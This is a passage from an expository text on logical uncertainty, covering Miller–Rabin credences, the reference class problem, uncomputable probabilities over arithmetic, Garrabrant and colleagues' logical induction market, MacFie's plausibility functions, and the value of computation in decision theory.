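The agent now checks that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number. Half of all whole numbers pass the check for 2, two thirds of those also pass the check for 3, and four fifths of those also pass the check for 5, which leaves 8 in every 30. Every prime of this size passes, so primes are 30/8 times as common among the numbers that pass as among all whole numbers of this size. The agent's credence therefore rises to about 0.016.

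Trying more divisors soon becomes inefficient. Even if the agent tried all 78,498 primes below a million and none divided the number evenly, its credence that the number is prime would rise to only about 0.11.

The Miller–Rabin test does much better. It uses two facts about any odd prime n. If a is a whole number from 1 to n − 1, then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. The only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. In each round of testing an odd number n, the agent picks a at random from the same range and halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It computes the remainder of a^d, then squares repeatedly, stopping before the exponent gets back to n − 1. If n is prime, the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. Otherwise, n is composite, although the test does not produce a factor.

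For n = 91, n − 1 is 90 and d is 45, so the test uses only a^45. With a = 2 the remainder is 57, which proves that 91 is composite. With a = 9 the remainder is 1, so 91 wrongly passes. This happens for 18 of the 90 possible values of a. No odd composite number passes for more than a quarter of the possible values of a.

A prime passes every round, and a composite number passes a round with probability at most 1/4, so each pass multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least four. The odds are about 1 to 60 before the first round and at least 17,000 to 1 after ten passes.

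| What the agent has worked out | Credence that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| Its size | 0.0043 |
| 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it | 0.016 |
| It has also passed 3 rounds of the test | at least 0.51 |
| It has passed 5 rounds | at least 0.94 |
| It has passed 10 rounds | above 0.9999 |

The number was prime or composite all along, so these credences are dynamic probabilities in Good's sense, although the agent needs some random choices as well as arithmetic to reach them. A modern computer can settle within seconds whether a hundred-digit number is prime, so the credences are useful to an agent that has less time or a much longer number.

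### Which numbers to count it with

The figure of 0.016 describes a large group of numbers, but the agent is betting on only one of them. If someone drew that number at random from a range near 10^100, the chance that it is prime equals the density of primes in the range. If the number came from somewhere else, the agent has to decide which other numbers to group it with, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*.

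An agent's credence that 10^100 + 1 is prime can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. The number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so an agent that groups it with other numbers of similar size that passed those checks gives it a credence of 0.016. But 10^100 is the 25th power of 10^4, and x + 1 always divides x^25 + 1, so 10,001 divides 10^100 + 1. An agent that notices this should give it a credence of 0. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The narrowest class contains only the number itself, and its proportion of primes is either 0 or 1, so an agent would have to know whether the number is prime before it could use this class.

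Hacking's standard on its own permits any credence strictly between 0 and 1 that the number is prime, as long as the agent hasn't settled whether it is. The standard restricts credences more when the agent considers many numbers together. Suppose the agent knows that exactly 43 of the 10,000 numbers on a list are prime. In every world that is possible for the agent, 43 of the statements "this number is prime" are true, so its credences in the 10,000 statements must add up to 43. If it also has no reason to treat any number on the list differently from the others, each credence must be 0.0043.

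The agent can also judge the credence by how it performs over many bets, as with the digits of π. Out of 1,000 numbers near 10^100 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, usually about 16 are prime. If the agent pays 0.016 for each ticket that pays 1 when its number is prime, it will roughly break even. It can do better only by finding some way to tell which numbers are more likely to be prime.

This defence works only if the numbers the agent meets are like the ones it has counted. A person who wanted to win the agent's money could multiply two fifty-digit primes, and the result would pass the checks for 2, 3 and 5 every time. An agent that suspects this might start with a credence of one in a billion that the number is prime. If composites passed a quarter of the time, ten passed rounds would raise that credence to about 0.001, and ten more would raise it to about 0.999. The test's error rate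 holds for every odd composite number, whoever supplied it, because the randomness comes from the test. With enough rounds, two agents that start from very different reference classes will therefore agree, unless one of them started at 0.

Few mathematical questions have a test like this. Mathematicians have checked Goldbach's conjecture for the smallest even numbers, not a random sample, and nobody has a bound on how often a false conjecture of this sort would pass such a check. An agent that gives the conjecture a probability of 0.9 because of those checks relies much more on its choice of reference class than the agent with the prime does.

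### Probabilities that no program can compute

So far, the agent has dealt with a few statements at a time. A single rule that gives a coherent probability to every statement of arithmetic would be more convenient, because the agent would only have to look up the values it needs. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, studied probabilities for a language that contains arithmetic and statements about observations, such as "the 7th toss lands heads". They treated the arithmetic as background and gave every arithmetical truth probability 1.

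Alfred Tarski's theorem about truth shows that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. Suppose we number all the sentences of arithmetic, and some formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the numbers of the true ones. We can then use a method of Gödel's to build a sentence L that is true exactly when the formula does not hold of L's own number. The formula therefore leaves out a true sentence if L is true and includes a false one if L is false, so no such formula exists.

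No formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities that Gaifman and Snir studied. If one did, arithmetic could define its own truths as the sentences with probability 1, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Gaifman and Snir essentially stated this result without proving it, and Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove it in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. A procedure that takes a limit of guesses, or nests such limits finitely many times, can only produce functions that arithmetic can define, so no such procedure can produce these probabilities.

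Gaifman and Snir proposed a weaker test of definability. They showed that the probabilities of simple combinations of observations, such as "toss 5 lands heads and toss 7 does not", determine all the others, so they required only that these probabilities be definable in arithmetic. For independent tosses of a fair coin, they are easy to compute. But the statement "Goldbach's conjecture is true or the first toss lands heads" has probability 1 if the conjecture is true and 1/2 if it is false, and an agent can know how the coins behave without knowing which. Mercier and colleagues object that this test covers only statements with almost no arithmetic in them, although the reason for including arithmetic was to express richer hypotheses.

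One weaker requirement is that the agent be certain only about what the usual axioms for the whole numbers prove. This weakening makes no difference if the agent also follows a natural-looking rule that Gaifman introduced in 1964. Under the rule, the probability that every number has property F equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the axioms prove each case by direct calculation. The probability that the first n cases all hold is then 1 for every n, so the rule gives the whole conjecture probability 1. If the conjecture is false, the axioms prove that some case fails, so its probability is 0. An agent that gives the conjecture a probability of 0.9 therefore cannot meet both requirements. Mercier and colleagues show that the same is true of every sentence of arithmetic, so adding the rule restores all the certainties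 that the weaker requirement was meant to remove.

Without that rule, the agent can be certain of every case it checks and still doubt the general claim. The remaining requirements are that everything the axioms prove has probability 1, and that if the axioms prove two statements incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Probabilities like these can be defined in arithmetic. One way is to go through all the sentences in order, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case its negation is accepted. The accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0.

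An agent can approximate this list by treating each sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation. A new refutation may change the decisions about later sentences, but only finitely many sentences come before any given one, so each sentence's value eventually stops changing. Evidence never changes probabilities of 0 and 1, but it does change the probabilities obtained by averaging several lists that start from different assumptions about the observations.

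These probabilities are thus computable in the limit, like the answers to the halting question, but Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can compute them to a chosen accuracy. If one could, a program could also list a complete and consistent set of axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

A program like Turing's D gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could compute the probabilities. A program D could then use it to estimate the probability of "D prints 0" to within 1/4, and print 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. D's run is a finite calculation that the axioms can reproduce, so "D prints 0" has probability 0 if D prints 1, and probability 1 if D prints 0. If D prints 1, its estimate was above 1/2 but should have been at most 1/4. If D prints 0, its estimate was at most 1/2 but should have been at least 3/4. Both cases contradict the assumption that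 the estimate is accurate to within 1/4.

An agent that computes its credences with a program must therefore either be less than certain of something its axioms prove or break the addition rule. Mercier and colleagues think computability in the limit is of no practical help, because the agent never knows how close its current estimate is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run guarantees, but theirs usually come with rates of convergence. In 10,000 independent tosses of a fair coin, the observed frequency of heads will be within 0.01 of one half about 95% of the time.

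### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers think perfect rationality requires logical omniscience, though they accept that nobody can achieve it. Declan Smithies defends this view in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015). On his account, logical facts themselves give everyone a reason to believe them, even if nobody has found a proof. People fall short of this ideal because their minds are limited, and we do not usually blame them for it.

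Pettigrew tests this against the example of a first-year student using a four-row truth table to check whether a formula is a logical truth. The student grows more confident with each row that comes out true, and is certain after the fourth. It seems wrong to call the student irrational after the second row. A defender of the ideal can reply that the student is doing well for a beginner and that perfect reasoners would not need the table. Both descriptions seem accurate, but only Pettigrew's theory specifies how confident the student may be after two rows.

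Dogramaci also rejects the ideal, arguing that no reading of "ideally rational" makes omniscience a reasonable requirement. He proposes replacing rules for the credences an agent holds at any one time with rules for the steps of reasoning. The student could use these rules to decide how to respond to each row.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, keep the usual definition of coherence and measure how far an agent departs from it by comparing its sure loss with the size of its bets. An agent can then try to become less incoherent even though it never becomes fully coherent. However, the measure gives little guidance on a single digit of π, because the agent would have to know the digit to use it. If the digit is 1, an agent that sells a ticket on "the digit is 1" for 0.5 loses half the ticket's payoff, and one that sells it for 0.9 loses a tenth,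 so the measure is just the distance from the right answer.

Unlike the ideal, a standard based on what an agent has worked out is easy to meet by never thinking, because an agent that has ruled out very little has very few constraints to break. Pettigrew, following Hacking, answers that an agent is open to criticism when it skips reasoning that it should expect to be worth the time and effort. This still requires logical omniscience of agents that can reason without time or effort, and he thinks this is what is right about the ideal.

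Whether any computer could be such an agent depends on the kind of logic. Pettigrew's examples use the logic of "and", "or" and "not", where a truth table settles every case, so a computer with unlimited time and memory could be certain of every logical truth. The result of Mercier and colleagues shows that it could not do the same in arithmetic. An agent with fully coherent credences about arithmetic would have to do something no program can do, such as seeing the outcome of an endless search.

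Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for something in between, such as requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. A program could meet such a requirement step by step, because it never has to know in advance which statements have proofs. Another possibility is to let a program's credences be incoherent at every stage, as long as they become coherent in the limit.

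## Logical induction, a market that prices unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program whose credences start out incoherent and become coherent in the limit. The paper treats the program's credence in a sentence as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The program has to buy and sell at its own prices, as in a Dutch book argument, but here the bookmakers are computer programs with limited time. It may lose money to them, as long as none of them can keep winning forever while risking a limited amount.

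### Theorems, prices and traders

A slow program lists theorems in the background. By day n it has listed a finite set of sentences, and it never removes any. For example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a program a *deductive process* and compare it to a database where mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

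Each day the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. We can picture these prices in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. "Logical Induction" constructs the agent so that only finitely many entries in each column differ from 0, which lets the agent write the column down.

A *trader* is a rule that places an order each day based on that day's prices and all earlier ones. For example, an order to buy three shares at 0.4 and sell two at 0.3 costs 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its rule for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The number of steps allowed grows each day, but proving the sentences being traded may take far more.

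The size of an order must also change continuously with the prices. A trader that stops buying at 0.4 must reduce its order gradually as the price rises to 0.4, rather than buying a whole share at every price below that.

A trader can make money without knowing what a sentence means. For example, when a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy a share of the cheaper one and sell a share of the more expensive one. The two shares always pay the same amount, so the trader keeps the difference in price.

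### When a trader exploits the market

A share in an unproved sentence has no settled value, so the definition values a trader's holdings in each world that is still possible. A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is still possible on day n if it makes every sentence listed so far true. These worlds are much like Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, except that the list of theorems determines which ones remain. In each possible world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash, plus 1 for every share it owns in a sentence true in that world, minus 1 for every such share it has sold.

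A trader *exploits* the market if these values, across all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 0.5, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent 4.5, all of which it would lose in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10 on, each share is worth 1 in every remaining world, so the trader gains 0.5 a day forever. It exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while it never risks more than 4.5. Buying a share a day in a sentence that the process never settles does not exploit the market, because the possible losses also grow without limit.

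A trader can profit from sentences that will never be settled. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B on its own. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3, spending 5. Once the process lists "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least 10 and the trader is at least 5 ahead.

The criterion does not require logical omniscience. A trader with the right digit of π built into its program can take some money from an agent that prices the digit at 0.5, but only until the process has listed the digit and the price has moved to match. This limited gain does not count as exploitation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that a program could use logical induction to have graded confidence, before it finds a proof, in what another program will do.

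### How the program sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. The construction starts with a list of traders, each a program paired with a time limit that is polynomial in the day number n. If the program does not produce a valid trading rule within the limit, that entry does not trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

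Next, each trader gets copies with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. A copy with budget b shrinks any order that could take the value of its holdings below −b in some world that is still possible, and it stops trading for good if the value of the original trader's holdings has already fallen that far. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so one of its copies has a budget large enough that its orders never need to shrink, and that copy exploits the market too.

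The combined trader then adds together all the copies' orders, giving a weight of 1/2^(k+b) to the copy of the k-th trader that has budget b. Only the first n traders take part on day n. The combined trader can lose at most 2, the weighted sum of all the budgets. If any copy could win without limit, the combined trader could too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's winnings and the other copies can lose at most 2 between them.

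The agent therefore faces only the combined trader, and it can compute that trader's orders at any prices before publishing them. Suppose the agent raised each sentence's price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowered it by the number the trader would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. The agent looks for prices that this adjustment would leave unchanged. The trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so the adjustment does too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem such prices exist. At those prices the combined trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it cannot make money in any world.

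Suppose there is one sentence, with price p. One trader orders 0.9 − p shares and another orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. If the first trader has twice the weight of the second, the combined order is zero when 2(0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 0, which gives a price of 0.7. If orders did not have to vary continuously with the price, there might be no such price. For example, a trader that buys one share at any price below 0.4 and sells one at any price of 0.4 or above never places an order of zero, so if it were the only trader, no price would balance the market.

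The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the agent searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the combined order on day n can gain at most 1/2^n in any world. Over all days these gains add up to less than 1, so the combined trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

### A trader who buys digits of π

Let the sentence for day n be "the A(n)-th binary digit of π is 1", where A is the Ackermann function, a computable function that grows extremely fast. The sentences are short, but the deductive process takes so long to settle them that no trader can wait for the answer before placing an order.

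One possible trader buys one share of the day's sentence if the price is 0.39 or less, nothing if it is 0.4 or more, and part of a share in between. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so after buying one it waits for the process to settle that digit. Its time is limited, so it may detect a settled digit late, which only delays its next purchase.

Suppose the price stays at 0.35. The trader gains 0.65 on a share if the digit is 1 and loses 0.35 if it is 0. If half of the digits it bets on are 1, it will be about 150 ahead after 1,000 settled shares. It might lose money at first, but as the proportion of 1s approaches a half, its total eventually grows without limit. Its one unsettled share puts only another 0.35 at risk, so its losses are limited and it exploits the market.

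So in a logical inductor, the price of the day's sentence is 0.39 or less on only finitely many days. A trader with a threshold of 0.49 rules out slightly higher prices in the same way, and traders that sell rule out prices above a half. The price of day n's sentence on day n therefore tends to one half.

This argument works only if half of the digits *that the trader bets on* are 1. It isn't enough for half of all the digits to be 1, because the trader chooses its days based on prices, and the digit might usually be 0 on those days. The theorem therefore assumes that the digits are 1 half the time on every infinite set of days that a quick rule could select from the date and the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence *pseudorandom*. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense.

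The argument also does not apply to a single digit. If an agent prices one remote digit at 0.35 until the process settles it, traders can make only a limited amount from the mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 were set to 0.

### Prices that arrive before proofs

The price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 0.3 and sell it at 0.6, making 0.3 each time without ever holding more than one share.

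The limiting prices are also coherent. Suppose A and B are incompatible, but the price of "A or B" settles at 0.1 below the sum of their prices. Once the process has proved them incompatible, a trader can buy a share of "A or B" and sell one share each of A and B every day. The payoffs cancel out in every remaining world, leaving the trader a profit of 0.1 a day. This is an ordinary Dutch book, except that the trader waits for the proof. Similar traders force the price of every theorem to 1 and of every refutable sentence to 0.

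These limits alone would not be very impressive, since an agent that prices every sentence at 0 until it sees a proof, and at 1 afterwards, also ends up with the right price for every theorem. A logical inductor can reach the right price long before the proof arrives. Suppose a quick program can write down one theorem a day, but the proofs get longer so fast that the process that proves them falls further and further behind. The price of the n-th theorem on day n still tends to 1. The argument is the same as for the digits of π, with a frequency of 1 instead of one half. If the price kept falling below 0.99, a trader could buy one share at a time and make more than 0.01 on each when the proof came in.

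Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones. The market does not need a general proof that the source is reliable. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove that it always will. The price of "its n-th output is 0, 1 or 2" still tends to 1, because running the program would eventually prove each case.

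The result also applies to the halting bet. Suppose a quick program lists other programs. If they all halt, the price of "the n-th program halts" on day n tends to 1, however long they run. If none of them halts, the price of "the n-th program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for any computable function f, because a finite calculation refutes each of these sentences. This is enough for an agent betting on whether programs will halt by a deadline, though the price of "the n-th program halts" with no deadline may stay above 0.

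Prices also come to reflect relationships between sentences whose truth is still unknown. In the last example, the prices of "the n-th output is 0", "the n-th output is 1" and "the n-th output is 2" add up to nearly 1 on day n for large n, even if nobody can tell which is true. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each and waiting. Similarly, if exactly three of every seven sentences in some series are true, the seven prices add up to nearly 3.

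A harder case is a series in which the overall frequency of true sentences never settles to a limit, as in Briesen's example with ever longer blocks. Suppose that one remote digit of π decides the first sentence, a second digit decides the next 10, a third decides the next 100, and so on. A price of one half is sensible for each sentence, but an agent that uses it may find that a billion sentences in a row are true. A logical inductor's prices still tend to one half, provided that the digits look random to traders who wait for the answer to one bet before placing the next.

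Over time, the current price of a sentence also comes close to the market's forecast of its price on a chosen later day. If the two differed, a trader could profit by buying whichever is cheaper, a share in the sentence or a contract that pays the sentence's later price, selling the other, and closing both positions on the later day. So an agent that expects to be more confident after another week of thinking should already be more confident now.

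### Sentences that no proof will settle

The price of an independent sentence tends to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose it tended to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, spending less than 1 in total. The axioms do not refute the sentence, so some worlds where it is true always remain possible. In those worlds the value of the trader's shares grows without limit, so the trader would exploit the market. The price cannot tend to 1 either, because a similar trader could exploit the market by selling shares.

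This trader is never paid. Its winnings exist only in worlds that the deductive process has not excluded, so the argument would fail if only settled shares counted. Counting unsettled shares gave a sensible answer in the "A or B" case, but that trader was ahead in every remaining world, while this one is ahead in only some.

Prices like this are useful partly because the agent may later adopt the sentence, S, as an axiom. It can then price another sentence A given S by dividing the price of "A and S" by the price of S. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting prices, capped at 1, form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms.

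The theorem keeps the price at least C/2^c away from 0 and 1, where c is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a constant that depends on the market. This minimum distance is larger for sentences that a shorter program can print. Because the theorem doesn't determine the price itself, two agents could meet the criterion and still disagree about an independent sentence forever.

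For example, if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, the price on day n of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" tends to 1 for any computable f, but the price of the unrestricted claim, "no proof ends in a contradiction", tends to a limit below 1. An agent could therefore bet confidently that no search will find a contradiction by any given date and still be unsure whether one exists.

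The price of Goldbach's conjecture tends to 1 if the axioms prove it and to 0 if it is false. If it is true but independent of the axioms, its price tends to a value between 0 and 1, even though the price of each separate case tends to 1. This would break Gaifman's rule about general claims, but any coherent prices that are computable in the limit must break that rule.

### Computable prices with an uncomputable limit

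A program can compute a logical inductor's prices every day, but no program can compute fully coherent probabilities for arithmetic to a chosen accuracy. The prices become coherent only in the limit, which the agent never reaches. Until then, they can be badly incoherent. On day 17, for example, the price of "A and B" might be 0.12 while the price of B is 0.01.

The limiting prices are computable in the limit, like the answers in the halting bet, and again there is no general way to know how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price outside some margin after the day calculated for that margin. Only the first search can succeed for a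 theorem, and the second must succeed for any other sentence, because that sentence's price tends to something below 1. No program can tell theorems from non-theorems in arithmetic, so no program can calculate these waiting times.

An agent with computable prices also has to deal with daily versions of the program D, which prints the opposite of what the agent's estimate suggests. D_n computes the day-n price of "D_n prints 0" and prints 0 exactly when that price is below one half. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n tends to one half. If the cut-off were 0.8, the price would tend to 0.8, getting so close that traders could not reliably tell whether it was above or below the cut-off. After day n, the agent can work out what D_n printed and correct the price.

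### What the market costs

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their algorithm for practical use. Each day, it tries candidate lists of prices one after another and checks each against every relevant combination of truth values. There can be far too many combinations to check in practice, as with Gaifman's stock of sentences. The researchers compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. The theory's basic idea of rewarding accurate experts is still common in statistics and machine learning.

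The proof also allows mistakes to last a very long time. Suppose the trader in digits of π is 20th on the list and never loses more than 10 in total. The weight on its copy with a budget of 10 is 1/2^30. The combined trader gains less than 1 and the other copies lose at most 2, so this copy must win less than 3 × 2^30, or about 3.2 billion. Reaching that limit at 0.15 per share would take about 21 billion purchases, each waiting for a proof about a remote digit. The price might well correct itself much sooner, but this argument does not guarantee it. Placing the trader 20th is also generous, because if the list takes programs in order of length, a trader whose program is 100 bits long could be in about 2^100th place.

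When Garrabrant and colleagues describe a price as right "in a timely manner", they mean that the n-th sentence has nearly the right price on day n once n is large enough. They put no limit on how large n has to be. Reichenbach's rule has the same weakness, although a logical inductor has to get many more things right in the long run. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also admit, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that the way the prices update is not very transparent. An agent that has just proved a useful lemma may therefore have no simple account of how much its other credences should change.

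Another problem for an agent making decisions is that the prices respond to proofs, not payoffs. An agent that keeps choosing between a sure 0.6 and a digit of π finds out each digit when it gets paid, but a logical inductor can't use the digit until the deductive process lists it. The algorithm also does not direct its computation towards the sentence the agent has to bet on, which Savage wanted from a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking. And when a sentence is about the agent's own choice, even a good price for it is not enough by itself to determine what the agent should choose.

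### Fair bets without a market

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, also starts from bets but judges them more simply. His agent has a *plausibility function*, a program that takes any yes-or-no question from some class and returns a number between 0 and 1, the price the agent considers fair for a bet on "yes". He considers only classes of questions that an algorithm could answer correctly given enough time. He leaves out independent sentences because a bet on one has no outcome.

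MacFie compares two such functions by scoring their answers, for instance by the squared distance from the truth, and averaging the scores over the questions the agent is likely to meet. The best function has the lowest average score among those that run within a fixed computing limit.

Suppose half the questions in a class have an easily checked feature. The answer is "yes" to 90% of the questions with the feature and 30% of those without it. An agent that gives "yes" a plausibility of 0.6 on every question has an average score of 0.24. An agent that checks for the feature and answers 0.9 or 0.3 gets 0.15. A function that works out every answer would score 0, but it might take too long. If no allowed function can distinguish the questions any further, 0.9 and 0.3 are the right plausibilities for an agent with these resources.

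If MacFie judged functions by their worst score instead of their average, the best one would assign every question a probability of one half, unless the agent could solve the whole class exactly. But averaging requires someone to specify how likely each question is, which brings back the reference class problem. Logical induction needs no such distribution, because no efficient trader can exploit its market on any sequence of sentences that can be generated quickly. However, logical induction has no guarantee for any particular day, while MacFie's model can rank two functions on questions of a given length.

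Gödel once suggested that we can already estimate the probability of some general claims about whole numbers. His example was that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the n-th and the n²-th is not 0. He thought the probability approaches 1 as we check more values of n. The logician George Boolos asked how far we would have to check before the probability passed 0.999. In MacFie's model, this question has no answer for the claim on its own. The claim may have neither a proof nor a refutation, and if it has either, a function could have the right answer built in. We can only judge a general method for a class of questions, and Gödel's claim belongs to many classes.

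The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that papers around 2100 would announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999. MacFie thinks such figures would always be partly subjective. Two mathematicians could agree on every calculation and still publish different numbers because they had grouped the conjecture with different problems or allowed themselves different amounts of computing. His model takes the limit on computing as given, so it does not determine how long either should have kept working.

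## Choosing on a best guess, and deciding when to stop thinking

How long an agent should work on a question depends on what it will do with the answer. If it only has to choose between two options, it can often stop long before it knows the truth.

### The likeliest answer and the best act

An agent could pick the answer it thinks likeliest and act as if that answer were true. Or it could maximize expected utility, which means weighting the value of each action under every possible answer by its credence in that answer. The two methods can lead to different choices when a wrong guess would do much more harm than a right one would do good.

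Suppose an agent needs a large prime for a cipher. Its candidate has passed five rounds of the Miller–Rabin test, so the agent's credence that the number is prime is 0.94. Using a prime gains 1, using a composite number loses 100 because it makes the cipher easy to break, and discarding the candidate gains nothing. The expected utility of using the number is 0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 100 = −5.06, so the agent should discard it or keep testing, even though the number is probably prime and using it would be best if it were. Using the number is better than discarding it only when the credence is above 100/101, or about 0.990.

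An agent that acts on its best guess also ignores any option that is not the best under at least one possible answer. Suppose it can choose only one of a ticket that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1, a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 0, and a sure 0.6. Whatever the digit is, one of the tickets pays more than 0.6, so this agent always takes a ticket. But with a credence of 0.5, each ticket is worth only 0.5, so the sure amount is the best choice, as it is for any credence between 0.4 and 0.6.

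The two methods agree when there is one option for each answer, all right guesses are equally good and all wrong guesses are equally bad. The daily halting bet met these conditions, so a guess without a probability was enough. To decide whether to find out more, an agent also needs to estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong.

### What a calculation is worth

Suppose the agent now chooses between the sure 0.6 and a single ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 1, again with a credence of 0.5. Without further thought, it takes the 0.6. If it could compute the digit first, it would take the ticket when the digit is 1 and the sure amount when the digit is 0, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The calculation therefore has a *value of computation* of 0.2, which is the expected gain in payoff from thinking further, before subtracting the cost of thinking.

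A rough calculation can also have value. Suppose a quick test gives the right digit 80% of the time, whichever digit it is. If the result is 1, the agent's credence in 1 rises to 0.8 and it takes the ticket. If the result is 0, that credence falls to 0.2 and it takes the sure amount. Its expected payoff with the test is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. This is 0.1 more than the sure amount, so the test is worth 0.1.

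A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing here, because even after a result of 1 the ticket is worth only 0.55, and the agent still takes the 0.6. In general, a test that is right with probability a is worth (a − 0.6)/2 if a is above 0.6, and nothing otherwise. Information can be worth nothing even when the stakes are high. More data from the drug trial described earlier would be worth nothing to the regulator, however many patients the drug might harm, because both hypotheses predict the same data.

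### Why it is not enough to drop omniscience

For a logically omniscient agent, no calculation has any value, since the agent already knows the result. Elga and Rayo (2021) show how strange this is in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note nearby, which would take a little effort to read. Reading the note is obviously reasonable. But in the standard theory, Watson is already certain of the answer, so he would be wrong to make the effort.

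Elga and Rayo argue that one easy repair, keeping the rule of maximising expected utility but allowing any credences at all, leaves too few constraints. Watson could then be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. We might add that when one sentence obviously entails another, the agent's credence in the second must be at least as high as in the first. But the agent would then also have to respect entailments that are not obvious, because a long proof is a chain of obvious steps, and if credence never falls from one line to the next, it cannot be lower at the end than at the start.

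Incoherent credences also leave it unclear what to maximise. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, somebody has to press a piano key with one finger of the left hand. "Use second finger from left" and "use fourth finger from right" describe the same act, but the two descriptions may have different expected utilities if the person's credences are incoherent. The same problem arises with evidence. A person who steps outside might reach different credences by updating on "sunny and windy" than by updating on "windy and sunny". Elga and Rayo think that these questions may have answers, but that a decision theory must supply them.

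In their own theory, an agent has several sets of credences, each coherent, for use in different circumstances. A person may know that "dreamt" is an English word and still fail to think of it when looking for a six-letter crossword answer ending in MT. This person has one set of credences when the word is in mind and another when it is not, and should maximise expected utility using whichever set applies at the time. Each set conforms to the obvious logical relations among the sentences the person is attending to. Attending to new sentences makes more logical facts available.

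Thinking is then one of the agent's options. In Elga and Rayo's story, Moriarty's associate offers Watson, for £5, a ticket that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson has not worked through it. If his credence in it is 0.3, buying the ticket at once has an expected gain of 0.3 × £100 − £5 = £25. If he first works out whether the sentence is true, and buys only if it is, the expected gain is 0.3 × £95 = £28.50. He should therefore think first if it costs him less than £3.50. In the story, he examines the sentence part by part and declines the bet.

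The simple version of this theory can still demand too much. In Dogramaci's example, someone is considering whether a card is an ace and whether it is a heart. The theory requires this person to give "ace or heart" a credence of 16/52 immediately, although a reasonable person might need a moment to notice that adding the four aces to the thirteen hearts counts the ace of hearts twice. Elga and Rayo accept the example and expect any realistic account of what is obvious to people to be messy.

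### When free information helps

If thinking were free, perhaps an agent should always do more of it. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s.

The proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. For each act j and each possible result k of an experiment, let g(k, j) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected utility of the act given that result. An agent that chooses now must pick one act and add up its numbers over all the results. An agent that waits can pick the act with the largest number for each result. The sum of the largest numbers is at least as big as the sum for any one act:

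Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

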